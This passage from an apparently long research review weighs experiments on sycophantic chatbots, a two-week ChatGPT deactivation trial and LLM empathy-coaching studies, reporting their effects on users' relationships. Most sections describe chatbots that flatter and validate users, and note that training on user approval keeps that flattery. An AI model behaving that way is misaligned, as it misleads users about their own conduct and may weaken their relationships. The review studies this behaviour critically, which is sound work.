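In July, *Science* printed an exchange about the paper, which it had published in March. In a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments established a causal link but questioned the comparison with humans, arguing that popular online comments and expert advice may not resemble ordinary social life, in which people also flatter one another. Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the role people expect a chatbot to play. They had chosen advisers with no stake in the dispute because many users see chatbots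 as neutral outsiders. They added that paid online raters had given similar results, but that it remained an open question whether close friends would respond more like the chatbots or less like them.

A friend has more reason to soften criticism than a stranger on Reddit does, because a friend has a relationship to keep up. If friends side with people about as often as chatbots do, someone who takes a quarrel to a chatbot instead of a friend hears no less criticism as a result. Meng's objection does not affect the experiments that follow, however, because they compare one chatbot with another.

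### Eight rounds about a real quarrel

For their most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues looked for people who remembered a conflict like one of four examples: a dispute over the boundaries of a relationship, interfering in someone else's business, excluding someone, or making someone uncomfortable. According to a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 881 of the 1,713 recruits did not pass this screening and another 32 failed an attention check, which left 800.

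Suppose a participant once left a friend out of a weekend trip. She discusses the quarrel with a chatbot for eight rounds, taking the conversation wherever she likes. The chatbot is GPT-4o with a hidden instruction, assigned at random, to treat her actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Afterward she rates from 1 to 7 how far she was in the right. On the same scale, she rates whether she should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about herself so that it would not happen again. The researchers average these last three ratings into a score for willingness to repair the conflict. They then tell her which version she had and that its stance was not a real judgment of her.

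In two simpler experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes and read a single approving or disapproving reply. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored on the seven-point scales after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply warm or machine-like | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
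| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Judging by the published confidence intervals, the differences in the live experiment were about 0.6 standard deviations for people's belief that they were in the right and about a quarter of a standard deviation for their willingness to repair the relationship. The first is large for a single conversation. The effects were about one and a half to three times as big when people imagined the dispute, perhaps because they had no memories or settled opinions to set against the reply. The Decoder reported that willingness to apologize or resolve conflicts fell "by up to 28%", which is the figure from the first imagined dispute. The drop in the live conversations was 10%.

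Participants who imagined being in a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Writing a message is closer to real behavior than giving a rating, although nobody had to send it. Neither the warmth of the reply nor who had supposedly written it detectably changed people's judgments or their willingness to make amends.

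The transcripts of the live conversations suggest one reason for the effect. The approving chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disapproving one did so much more often. A user who hears only about her own reasons has less reason to consider how the other person sees the situation. The researchers did not vary this feature separately, so this explanation is still a plausible guess.

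The design had no neutral chatbot, a serious limitation that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared approval with condemnation. The gap between the two groups could mean that flattery made people less willing to apologize, that condemnation made them more willing, or both. The design also had no group that talked to no chatbot, which is the comparison that matters for someone who would otherwise have kept the quarrel to herself.

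It is also unclear whether more willingness to apologize was good in the live conversations. Reddit's readers had found the person at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants had presumably been treated badly themselves. One version of the chatbot told those people that their conduct was morally unacceptable, and an apology made in response would hardly benefit the relationship.

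In the announcement by Stanford University (2026), Cheng worries that people will lose the skills for dealing with difficult social situations. The experiments can't test this, because they measured people's intentions within minutes of a single conversation or reply. People would lose these skills only after avoiding or badly handling many quarrels.

### Why talking to a friend might seem harder afterward

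Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot, which actively supported the user's views, with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Language models tend to validate users even without being asked to, so the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone.

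The researchers first asked 228 people with a personal problem what they wanted from an adviser. Those asked about someone close to them put much more weight on emotional support (0.77 SD) and on having their strengths recognized (0.64 SD) than those asked about an AI, but both groups wanted practical information equally. In a second experiment, 391 people discussed their problem with one of the two chatbots. The sycophantic one scored higher on emotional support (0.54 SD) and on recognizing people's strengths (0.73 SD), the two kinds of support that people in the first experiment wanted more from someone close to them. It also scored higher on giving people confidence about what to do next (0.39 SD), but no higher on information.

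In a third experiment, 592 people named the person they would normally turn to, talked to a chatbot about their problem, and predicted how a conversation with that person would go. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 SD, p = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26 SD). Both differences were somewhat larger among people who named a friend or relative than across the whole sample, which also included people who named a romantic partner.

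The feeling of having talked enough may be the more important of the two. If it leads people not to call a friend, the chatbot is displacing social contact in a way that reports of time spent tend to miss. But nobody checked whether people made the calls. Participants only predicted how a conversation would go, and someone who expects a friend to be slow to understand may change their mind soon after they start talking.

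### Three weeks of personal advice

The longest experiment started with 1,400 American adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and the analysis covers 1,364 of them. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning, or no chatbot.

Participants assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, each with at least seven turns. They chose from 16 topics about questionable actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Flattery is most likely to mislead people about such actions, so the results may overstate its effects in a typical month of use. The chatbots did not remember earlier conversations. About 84% of the people in the chatbot groups completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ detectably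 between conditions.

The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Status in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 | Primary |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 (not significant) | Primary |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 (not significant) | Primary |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 (not significant) | Primary |
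| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Exploratory |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 (not significant) | Not primary |

Both groups were fairly satisfied with their real-world social interactions, but people with the sycophantic chatbot averaged 5.51 on the seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.022). However, satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the groups did not differ significantly on three of the four outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. The result should be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

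The title's phrase "over time" could also mislead, because the figures show that one group was less satisfied than the other across three weeks of surveys, not that satisfaction fell.

The group without a chatbot might have cleared this up, but it answered only the first and last surveys, and the article reports the satisfaction result as a contrast between two chatbots. This leaves two possible explanations. Flattery may have made people less content with their friends than they would have been otherwise. Or the neutral chatbot may have helped people see their friends more generously by laying out several sides of each problem, while the sycophantic one had no effect. The practical advice depends on which explanation is right, because flattering chatbots do harm under the first but only miss a chance to help under the second.

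Ibrahim and colleagues do compare chatbot users with the group without a chatbot on general well-being. Users of all three chatbots fared about equally well, and they showed signs of feeling slightly better than people who used none. The researchers call this result only suggestive. The comparison group had nothing to do between its two surveys, so the routine of regular sessions could explain the difference.

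Time with others hardly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups, so the researchers conclude that flattery changed how people saw their social lives but not what they did. This fits the data, though three weeks is a short time for friendships to lapse, and participants reported their own time with others. The change in advice-seeking could be an early step toward displacement. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot said they were nearly as inclined to bring it a personal problem as to go to friends or family. This stated inclination was no stronger among participants with weak social networks, so it wasn't limited to a few isolated people.

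### Are friends being compared with a chatbot?

The researchers think satisfaction was lower because a chatbot that understands people effortlessly raises the standard by which they judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by their chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A mediation analysis attributed 41% of the difference in satisfaction to this narrower gap, and found no similar effect from feeling understood by the chatbot alone.

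The gap is the difference between how well people feel understood by friends and family and how well they feel understood by the chatbot. The first rating would correlate with satisfaction even if nobody ever compared a friend with a chatbot. For example, two people might both rate their chatbot's understanding at 5, while one rates her friends at 6 and the other rates his at 5. She has the larger gap and is probably happier with her social life because her friends understand her. Flattery seems to have narrowed the gap mainly by raising the chatbot's rating, since feeling understood by other people did not differ detectably. The analysis could therefore combine two unrelated facts into what looks like a causal chain.

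A rival explanation is that people came away thinking worse of those they had quarreled with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This counts against the explanation, though resentment might take more than one conversation to build up.

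### Two results that seem to conflict

That null result is surprising given the *Science* paper, in which one conversation made people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. Rival laboratories don't explain the difference, since Cheng and Lee worked on both papers, and the underlying model probably doesn't either, since both teams used GPT-4o.

The experiments differed most in their control chatbots. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared approval with neutrality, a smaller contrast. If a neutral chatbot had left Cheng's participants halfway between her two groups, flattery would account for about 0.3 SD of the difference in how strongly people felt they were in the right, and about 0.13 SD of the difference in their willingness to repair the relationship. An experiment on 1,099 people, split evenly between two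 chatbots, would usually detect an effect of 0.3 SD. It could easily miss one of 0.13 SD, because an estimate below about 0.12 SD would not reach significance. Flattery may also account for less than half of the differences in the *Science* paper, in which case condemnation caused most of them.

The teams also asked about different things. A man may become more certain that he was right to walk out of his sister's party without blaming her more, and he may understand her side but still not want to apologize. Cheng's evidence on perspectives came from the chatbots' replies, not from what participants thought. The papers partly agree on this point, because Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other chatbots' advice. Its users apparently remembered the other side even though the chatbot seldom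 mentioned it.

The choice of conflicts probably explains less. For the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues picked cases in which Reddit readers blamed the writer and GPT-4o did not, so an approving reply was almost bound to be misleading. That may have enlarged the effects, but smaller effects also appeared when people brought ambiguous conflicts of their own.

The different controls and the different questions could each explain the apparent conflict, and comparing the two papers isn't enough to separate their effects. A single trial could do so if it included approving, neutral and disapproving chatbots and a group with no conversation, and asked everyone about blame, being in the right and apologizing. Without such a trial, the safest reading is that a chatbot's verdict can change people's view of a quarrel, and that the harm from flattery, compared with neutral advice, may be much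 smaller than the effects reported in the *Science* paper.

### What users choose, and whether a warning helps

People tend to like the chatbot that agrees with them. In the last of Ibrahim's five main experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it mainly said that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

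The majority was slim and came after three turns with each chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preference for a warm chatbot shrank over a month, and a preference for flattery could shrink too. The neutral version also lacked the validating phrases that ordinary chatbots use, so some people may have picked the other version because it sounded familiar.

In the *Science* paper's live experiment, people rated the approving chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The comparison was with a chatbot that had just condemned them, so both figures may reflect dislike of condemnation as much as a taste for flattery. Experiments by Naveed and Fain give some support to this explanation. About 400 people used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. The versions were an objective one told to put accuracy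 before agreement, the ordinary model, and two with added sycophancy. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one.

Each experiment had about 50 people per version, too few to detect modest differences. The ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic. Adding more flattery did not detectably raise users' approval, but removing flattery lowered it, so a developer who trains models on user approval would have reason to keep the flattery. Meng raised a related concern in the letter to *Science*, that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

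One way around this is to leave the chatbot as it is and warn people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the live conversation with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to the approving chatbot. One group saw no banner, a second read a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, and a third read a warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. A fourth group read the same warning with an added line about harm to relationships and well-being.

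The two explicit warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 SD but had no significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the conflict. People apparently became warier of the chatbot but still followed its advice. Similarly, participants in the earlier experiment rated replies labeled as AI lower but were just as swayed by them.

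The evidence that warnings fail is less firm than the title suggests. The researchers decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 SD. Neither explicit warning met that standard for participants' belief that they were in the right, where improvements of up to about 0.2 SD remain possible. For willingness to repair the relationship, the longer warning met the standard and the shorter one narrowly missed it. An improvement of 0.2 SD would still be small compared with the 0.6 SD difference between approval and condemnation in the original experiment.

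## The experiment that took AI assistants away for two weeks

The trials of Jessie, Sam, Replika and the steered Llama all asked people to talk to a chatbot, often about themselves. People mostly use ChatGPT for other things. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, cites a large analysis in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. To find out how ordinary use affects people's social lives, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. Those who stopped for longer became slightly less lonely and reported seeing more of other people.

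### Why taking a tool away answers a different question

When researchers give people a chatbot, they learn what happens when people start using it in a particular way. Fang and colleagues, for example, set everyone a daily minimum and gave many of them topics. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay existing users to stop, which shows how the tool affects people who have already arranged their lives around it. Dora Zhao, the lead researcher, told Dolan that the team wanted to study sustained use because AI assistants were already common when planning began. There may also soon be too few non-users for trials that introduce people to a chatbot.

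The two kinds of experiment can give different results even if both are sound. A commuter who gives up his car for two weeks will probably walk more, but he still lives twenty miles from his office, in a home he might not have chosen if he had never owned a car. Two weeks without ChatGPT is likewise unlikely to revive a friendship that lapsed during two years of using it. A break also brings the annoyance, or the novelty, of going without, which people who never used ChatGPT don't experience. So a 0.1 SD fall in loneliness during a break doesn't show that taking up ChatGPT had raised it by 0.1 SD.

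Each participant also gave up AI alone, while friends and colleagues kept using it. Someone who asked a colleague for help may have received an answer pasted from ChatGPT. The effect might be larger if a whole office gave up AI, because people would go back to asking each other questions.

An experiment that added AI use instead of removing it points to a similar effect. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a plan to randomly assign people either to have daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days or to carry on as usual. Fortune (2026) reports that those who had the conversations enjoyed them but became lonelier than the control group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Because the trial tested personal conversations, it can't show whether practical uses, such as asking for a spreadsheet formula, have similar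 effects.

### A fourteen-day break and a one-day break

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific to find people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, browsed mainly with Chrome and would give up AI for $40 a week. About 85% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 3.2% of participants' past chats.

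The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to the long break and 319 to the short one. They first sorted everyone by how much and for how long they had used ChatGPT, so that the groups would match on both. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Someone could still have used another company's assistant on a phone, and the researchers would have known only if that person told them.

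Participants answered full surveys before the break, after a week and at the end, with two shorter ones in between. They also sent in 11 daily reports on their mood, their working hours and the people they had seen. The researchers surveyed them again two weeks after the break.

The control group's one-day break makes the two groups easier to compare. If the control group had kept using AI, people who found going without it intolerable would have quit the treatment group but stayed in the control group. The controls would also have known that nothing was supposed to happen to them. With the one-day break, everyone joins a study about giving up AI and then gives it up for at least a day. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) had used the same design, with the control group leaving for one week and the treatment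 group for six. The comparison misses any effect of the first day, but this matters little when the treatment group's break lasts fourteen days.

### Less lonely, but no happier

After two weeks, people on the long break were 0.10 SD less lonely than the control group (p = 0.028), a difference of about one point on the full UCLA scale. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice as large as the estimate. People on the long break also met more people in person, spent more time socializing and reported more social support.

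Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change detectably. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* points out that the study did not establish whether people did less work in those hours or did it worse.

Two weeks after the break, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD (p = 0.02). This is larger than the earlier estimate, but the gap may not have grown, since the interval around the later figure (about 0.03 to 0.29 SD) easily includes the earlier one. Only around 70% of the original participants were still answering by then. Some people did not return to their old habits once they had their assistants back, which may explain why the estimate did not shrink as one would expect. Among 172 people on the long break who shared their records, ChatGPT use was lower in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks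 before it.

The evidence for an effect on loneliness is only suggestive. Zhao and colleagues planned the sample to detect differences of 0.3 SD, and a trial that is small for the effect it studies tends to overestimate that effect when it finds one. Loneliness was also one of four primary outcomes, alongside emotional state, well-being and basic psychological needs such as autonomy. The most conservative correction for four outcomes would require a p-value below 0.0125, and neither loneliness result meets it.

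Of the 263 people on the long break who finished, 49 used AI at least once anyway, but the researchers rightly kept them in the comparison. If those 49 gained nothing, the effect on the others would be about 0.12 SD.

### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues think loneliness fell because people went back to asking each other for help. During the break, participants described asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues, which they would otherwise have done with AI. ChatGPT might have given them an equally good recipe, but a call to a relative about a recipe usually moves on to other topics. The researchers cite earlier studies in which even brief exchanges were associated with better mood and a stronger sense of belonging. If they are right, AI can displace human contact even when people don't use it for company.

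The written accounts show that this happened to some people. Others described being less distracted or more present in conversation, which is closer to putting a phone away at dinner. According to The Jerusalem Post, about 42% of the responses described little or no change in social interaction. So the average may combine a noticeable change for some participants with little or none for many others.

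An exploratory mediation analysis linked the fall in loneliness to more socializing and greater satisfaction with it. However, the researchers randomized only the break, so the relationships between socializing, satisfaction and loneliness are subject to self-selection. Being satisfied with one's social life is also nearly the same as not being lonely.

It is not certain that practical use was responsible, because the break took away social conversations too. Dolan reports that roughly a fifth of participants had never used AI for social purposes, so about four-fifths had. Those conversations were a small share of the total, but one about a divorce may affect a person's loneliness more than fifty about spreadsheets. A study could separate the two effects by blocking only personal conversations for one group and only practical requests for another.

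People who had been using ChatGPT for longer before the study gained more from the break, but how much time they spent on it each day made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effect of AI on social life may change as people build it into their routines. Someone who has taken every question to ChatGPT for three years may have lost the habit of asking other people. But people chose when to start using ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ in other ways, such as working alone at a computer.

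The result on daily time counts against the idea that ChatGPT simply uses up hours people would have spent together, because if that were true, heavy users should have gained the most from stopping. It fits somewhat better with the idea that ChatGPT displaces help people would have got from each other. Neither result deserves much weight, though, because a trial of this size can easily miss differences between subgroups, and this one included nobody who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day.

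### Unequal dropout

In the long-break group, 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. This gap is the trial's most serious weakness, because groups that start out alike can become different if different kinds of people drop out of each.

The difference in pay probably explains much of the gap. People on the long break could earn $80 for sticking to it, while the controls could earn $5.71 for their one day. After that day, the controls could earn only the survey fees, which came to $22.25 for the whole study.

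Suppose some people in both groups had an unexpectedly sociable June. Those in the control group might have got busy and stopped answering, while those on the long break had a reason to stay in touch with the researchers until the $80 arrived. The remaining controls would then be lonelier on average, and the break would seem to help even if it did nothing. If the loneliest controls were the ones who dropped out, the break would instead look less helpful than it was.

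A rough calculation shows how large such a bias would have to be. If the control group had kept as many people as the long-break group, 274 would have finished instead of 237. To cancel the whole difference of 0.10 SD, the 37 missing people would have to have been less lonely than the controls who stayed, allowing for how lonely they were at the start, by an average of

0.10 × 274 ÷ 37 ≈ 0.74 SD.

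That is a lot for two weeks, so unequal dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But if the 37 had been only 0.08 SD less lonely, the result would no longer have been statistically significant.

Zhao and colleagues addressed dropout in two ways. Their main model uses the answers people gave before they left, on the assumption that the recorded data account for any differences between those who left and those who stayed. They also ran an analysis that gives more weight to finishers who resemble the people who dropped out. If only half the people of some type finished, each finisher of that type counts twice. The weighted estimates were similar to the main ones in size and direction. This is somewhat reassuring, but both methods fail when people leave for reasons the surveys did not capture, such as having several weddings to attend.

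The weighted analysis also matters because the researchers changed their plan. They had registered in advance a simple model that compares the groups' final scores after adjusting for their starting scores, but their main results come from a model that uses every survey and adjusts for demographic characteristics. The change is defensible because more data usually give a more precise estimate, but it gives up some of the protection against flukes that registration provides. Zhao and colleagues disclosed the change, used the simpler type of model in their weighted analysis, and report that the results held without the demographic adjustments. With an original p-value of 0.028, though, estimates of a similar size could still fall on different sides of the threshold for significance.

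### What participants knew and what they were paid

Participants knew how long their own break was, which could create an expectation effect, where people report a change because they expect one or think the researchers hope for it. Someone who has gone two weeks without a useful tool, while repeatedly answering questions about how many people they have met, can probably guess what the study is about and may also want to feel that the sacrifice was worth it. Giving the control group a one-day break only partly solves this problem, because they had had ChatGPT back for almost two weeks by the final survey.

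The researchers had electronic records of ChatGPT use but relied on participants' own reports for loneliness and social contact. Even daily reporting doesn't prevent people from giving wishful answers.

If participants had simply wanted to report good news, or if the extra $74 had cheered them up, they would presumably have reported better moods. They did not, which is some evidence against both explanations. But if participants expected less AI to mean more human company, that expectation would explain the results as well as a real effect does. The $74 could also have paid for more socializing.

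The $40 a week also affected who took part. A woman who runs her business with ChatGPT would probably refuse that offer, and so might a man who talks to it every night because he has nobody else. The results therefore apply to people who can do without AI fairly easily. Someone as lonely as that man might have found the break much harder than they did, or might have benefited the most.

OpenAI helped pay the participants through a mental health research grant, though the findings are not what a sponsor would want. Zhao and colleagues state that they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the money and that OpenAI had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

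### People who gave up Facebook

The design comes from research on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Allcott and colleagues ran the later trials, of Facebook and Instagram, before the 2020 election. The table shows the control group's terms in brackets.

| What people gave up | Break | Payment for the break | Finished | Loneliness | Mood or well-being |
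|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, 2026 (625 people) | 14 days (1 day) | $80 ($5.71) | 80% | 0.10 SD lower | No detectable change |
| Facebook, 2018 (1,661) | 4 weeks (1 day) | $102 (nothing) | 99% | 0.03 SD lower (not significant) | 0.09 SD better |
| Facebook, 2020 (19,857) | 6 weeks (1 week) | $150 ($25) | 90% | Not reported | 0.06 SD better |
| Instagram, 2020 (15,585) | 6 weeks (1 week) | $150 ($25) | 86% | Not reported | 0.04 SD better |

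People who gave up AI felt less lonely, an effect that was not detected in people who left Facebook in 2018. The people who left Facebook did feel better in general, but no such improvement was detected among those who gave up AI. One plausible reason is that people use Facebook to keep in touch with friends, which is not what ChatGPT is for. Those who left Facebook reported spending more time with friends and family (0.16 SD), but some said they felt cut off. The two loneliness results are also closer than they look, because the interval for Facebook extends to a reduction of about 0.11 SD.

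The Facebook trials are another reason to be cautious about self-reported socializing. In 2018, participants reported spending much of the time they saved on offline activities. In 2020, the researchers tracked some participants' phones and found that about three-quarters of the time they no longer spent on Facebook went to other apps. People who gave up AI may also have overestimated how much more time they spent with other people.

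Expectation effects and dropout were smaller problems in the 2018 Facebook study. Allcott and colleagues asked participants whether they thought the researchers had an agenda, and 62% of each group said no or were not sure. The results were much the same among people who thought the study was meant to show that Facebook is bad. Fewer than 2% dropped out, perhaps because everyone, including the controls, could earn $15 for completing all the surveys and answering most of the daily text messages. A similar bonus might have kept more of the controls in the AI trial.

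The 2018 data also show that surveys can mislead. Before the break, heavier Facebook users had lower well-being, which implied that giving up Facebook would improve well-being by about 0.23 SD. The experiment found an improvement of 0.09 SD. In the 2020 data, estimates made without random assignment were wrong in directions that the researchers could not have predicted. The year-long survey of Character.AI users could have the same kind of error.

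## Trials that use chatbots to practise empathy and listening

Some researchers have built chatbots to teach people how to deal with each other, which none of the trials described so far tried to do. The chatbot plays a person in trouble, the user tries to comfort it, and the researchers score what the user writes. These trials are the strongest evidence that conversational AI can improve a relational capacity, though most don't show whether the improvement carries over to real people.

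### Comforting a simulated person

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 American adults to comfort a simulated person in each of three four-minute text conversations. The simulated people had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, lost a father or learned that their mother had cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in the training they received between conversations. One group received no feedback. A second watched two videos of a communication expert, 92 seconds in total. A third received about 120 words of feedback from an AI coach on the conversation they had just finished, and could ask the coach questions. The fourth had both the videos and the coach.

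GPT-4o rated each conversation on six behaviors, from 1 to 5. Three of them tend to make people feel heard: encouraging the other person to say more, validating their emotions, and showing understanding by paraphrasing what they have been through. The other three tend to do the opposite: giving advice nobody asked for, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing the other person's emotions. The overall score, which can run from −12 to 12, is

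empathy score = sum of the three helpful ratings − sum of the three unhelpful ratings.

One of the most improved participants first talked to a simulated woman who had just learned of her mother's cancer. The participant's first reply was "my mom was diagnosed with cancer last year", and a later one told her to take a leave of absence. After two rounds of coaching, the same participant told a man whose father had died "im so sorry to hear that. im here for you", then asked what he had most wanted his father to know. Some old habits remained, and the participant ended the conversation by telling him that his father wouldn't want him to feel sad.

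To see how many people improved, the researchers calculated for each participant

(average score in conversations 2 and 3 − score in conversation 1) ÷ standard error of the change.

The standard error reflects how much a person's score varies by chance from one conversation to the next. Anyone who reached 1.96 counted as reliably improved, a threshold that about 2.5% of people would be expected to reach by chance. In the group without feedback, 2.9% reached it, so practice alone had almost no effect. The figure was 9.0% with the videos, 21.6% with the coach and 26.3% with both. Some of the nearly four-fifths of coached participants who didn't reach the threshold may still have learned something, because three short conversations measure any one person imprecisely and a modest improvement would be too small to count.

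On average, the coach raised scores by 2.9 points. The paper reports this as 0.98 SD, but scores in the first conversation had an SD of 4.1 points, which would make the effect about 0.7 SD. That is still large for two short pieces of feedback. The videos raised scores by a little over half as much as the coach did, and reduced unsolicited advice by just as much. A minute and a half of video is a reasonable option for an organization that can't afford an AI coach.

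Coached people still wrote much more varied messages than language models doing the same task. They reused short fragments such as "it sounds like" in about a quarter of their conversations, but copied one of the coach's full suggestions in only about 1%.

### Who was marking the test

The coach, the simulated people and the judge all ran on GPT-4o, and the coach taught the six behaviors that the judge scored. Participants may therefore have learned what earns a high score from this particular judge. The simulated people's background stories also suited the lesson, because they specified that friends had already tried reassurance and that the person needed someone to acknowledge their feelings. This made advice the wrong response, whereas a real colleague who has lost her job may want to know whether anyone is hiring.

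To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues had 150 people compare pairs of conversations and pick the one that would make someone feel more heard. When the scores were one point apart, people picked the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. They picked it 73% of the time when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten. The scores therefore reflect something that people recognize, at least when the difference is large.

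The paper concludes that an observer would prefer a coached participant's later conversation about two-thirds of the time. This looks too high, because the paper's regression implies about 58% for a score gap of 2.9 points. The raters also judged conversations that the researchers had picked to cover the whole range of scores, so they did not directly compare people before and after coaching. Nor were the raters the people being comforted in these conversations.

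Participants' ratings of their own performance barely predicted their scores. After their conversations, 87% reported having shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o judged that only 9% had done so effectively. That gap could exist because GPT-4o was a strict judge, but strictness would not explain why people who rated themselves highly scored no better than people who didn't. Self-ratings explained at most 2.7% of the variation in scores, and questionnaires about empathy as a personality trait explained at most 0.4%.

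The researchers call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel for others but fail to express it. The result for personality is less surprising than it sounds, because the main questionnaire measures whether people catch other people's emotions, for example by growing anxious when they see someone fidget, and there is no strong reason why that should make them good at asking questions. A four-minute conversation is also a rough measure of skill, which weakens any correlation. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust studies that rely only on people's own reports of whether a chatbot has made them better listeners.

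### Practice with and without feedback

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, examined more closely what practice does by itself. They recruited 94 people with some education in fields such as psychology or social work and less than a year of counseling experience. Each had a ten-minute text conversation with a simulated patient, practiced with a second for 20 minutes and talked to a third for ten. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could read AI feedback on every reply they sent, with an explanation and a suggested alternative.

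Experienced counselors helped write the instructions, which told the patients to be difficult in realistic ways, such as by doubting encouraging words. Almost all the trainees found the patients authentic. Software trained on experts' judgments labeled each of the trainees' replies. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of each kind of reply between the first and last conversations, with the effect size (d) in standard deviations.

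| Kind of reply | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (d = −0.52) | +5.4 (not significant) | 15.0 (d = 0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (not significant) | +3.7 (d = 0.32) | 2.3 (not significant) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (not significant) | +6.6 (d = 0.36) | 4.1 (not significant) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (d = −0.39) | −5.5 (not significant) | 0.4 (not significant) |

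Trainees who received feedback asked better questions and got better at reflecting back what patients had expressed, while those who didn't showed less empathy than when they started. However, only the last column compares the randomly assigned groups, and it shows a clear effect of feedback only on empathy. Everyone met the same three patients in the same order, so the other columns can't separate learning from the change of patient. The software also made many mistakes, particularly with reflections, and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

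Louie and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in empathy. The first is that trainees learned from how the patients reacted. Because the patients resisted advice, trainees in both groups gave bad advice less often. But the patients did not respond differently to empathetic replies, so trainees without feedback saw no sign that empathy was worth the effort and gradually dropped it. The second is that the last patient revealed less emotion than the others, which led trainees to ask for information instead of responding to feelings.

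If the second explanation is right, some of the fall reflects a reticent patient rather than a loss of skill. But that explanation can't account for the gap between the groups, because the trainees who received feedback met the same patient. The first explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning trainees to a patient who opens up in response to empathy or to one who doesn't.

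Trainees who practiced without feedback could not tell that their empathy was falling, and they became more confident in their listening, reflections and open questions (d = 0.44). In interviews, many trainees still saw giving suggestions as central to the job, and one did not want to leave patients "with nothing, and nowhere to go".

The feedback also had drawbacks. One trainee who received criticism on six of seven replies concluded that nothing would ever satisfy the AI. Another, who had worked with addiction, objected that the feedback kept recommending empathy for a father with a history of substance abuse when a counselor should have been thinking about his children's safety. A fixed list of good listening habits is useful to a beginner, but following it isn't always right.

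### What this suggests about ordinary chatbots

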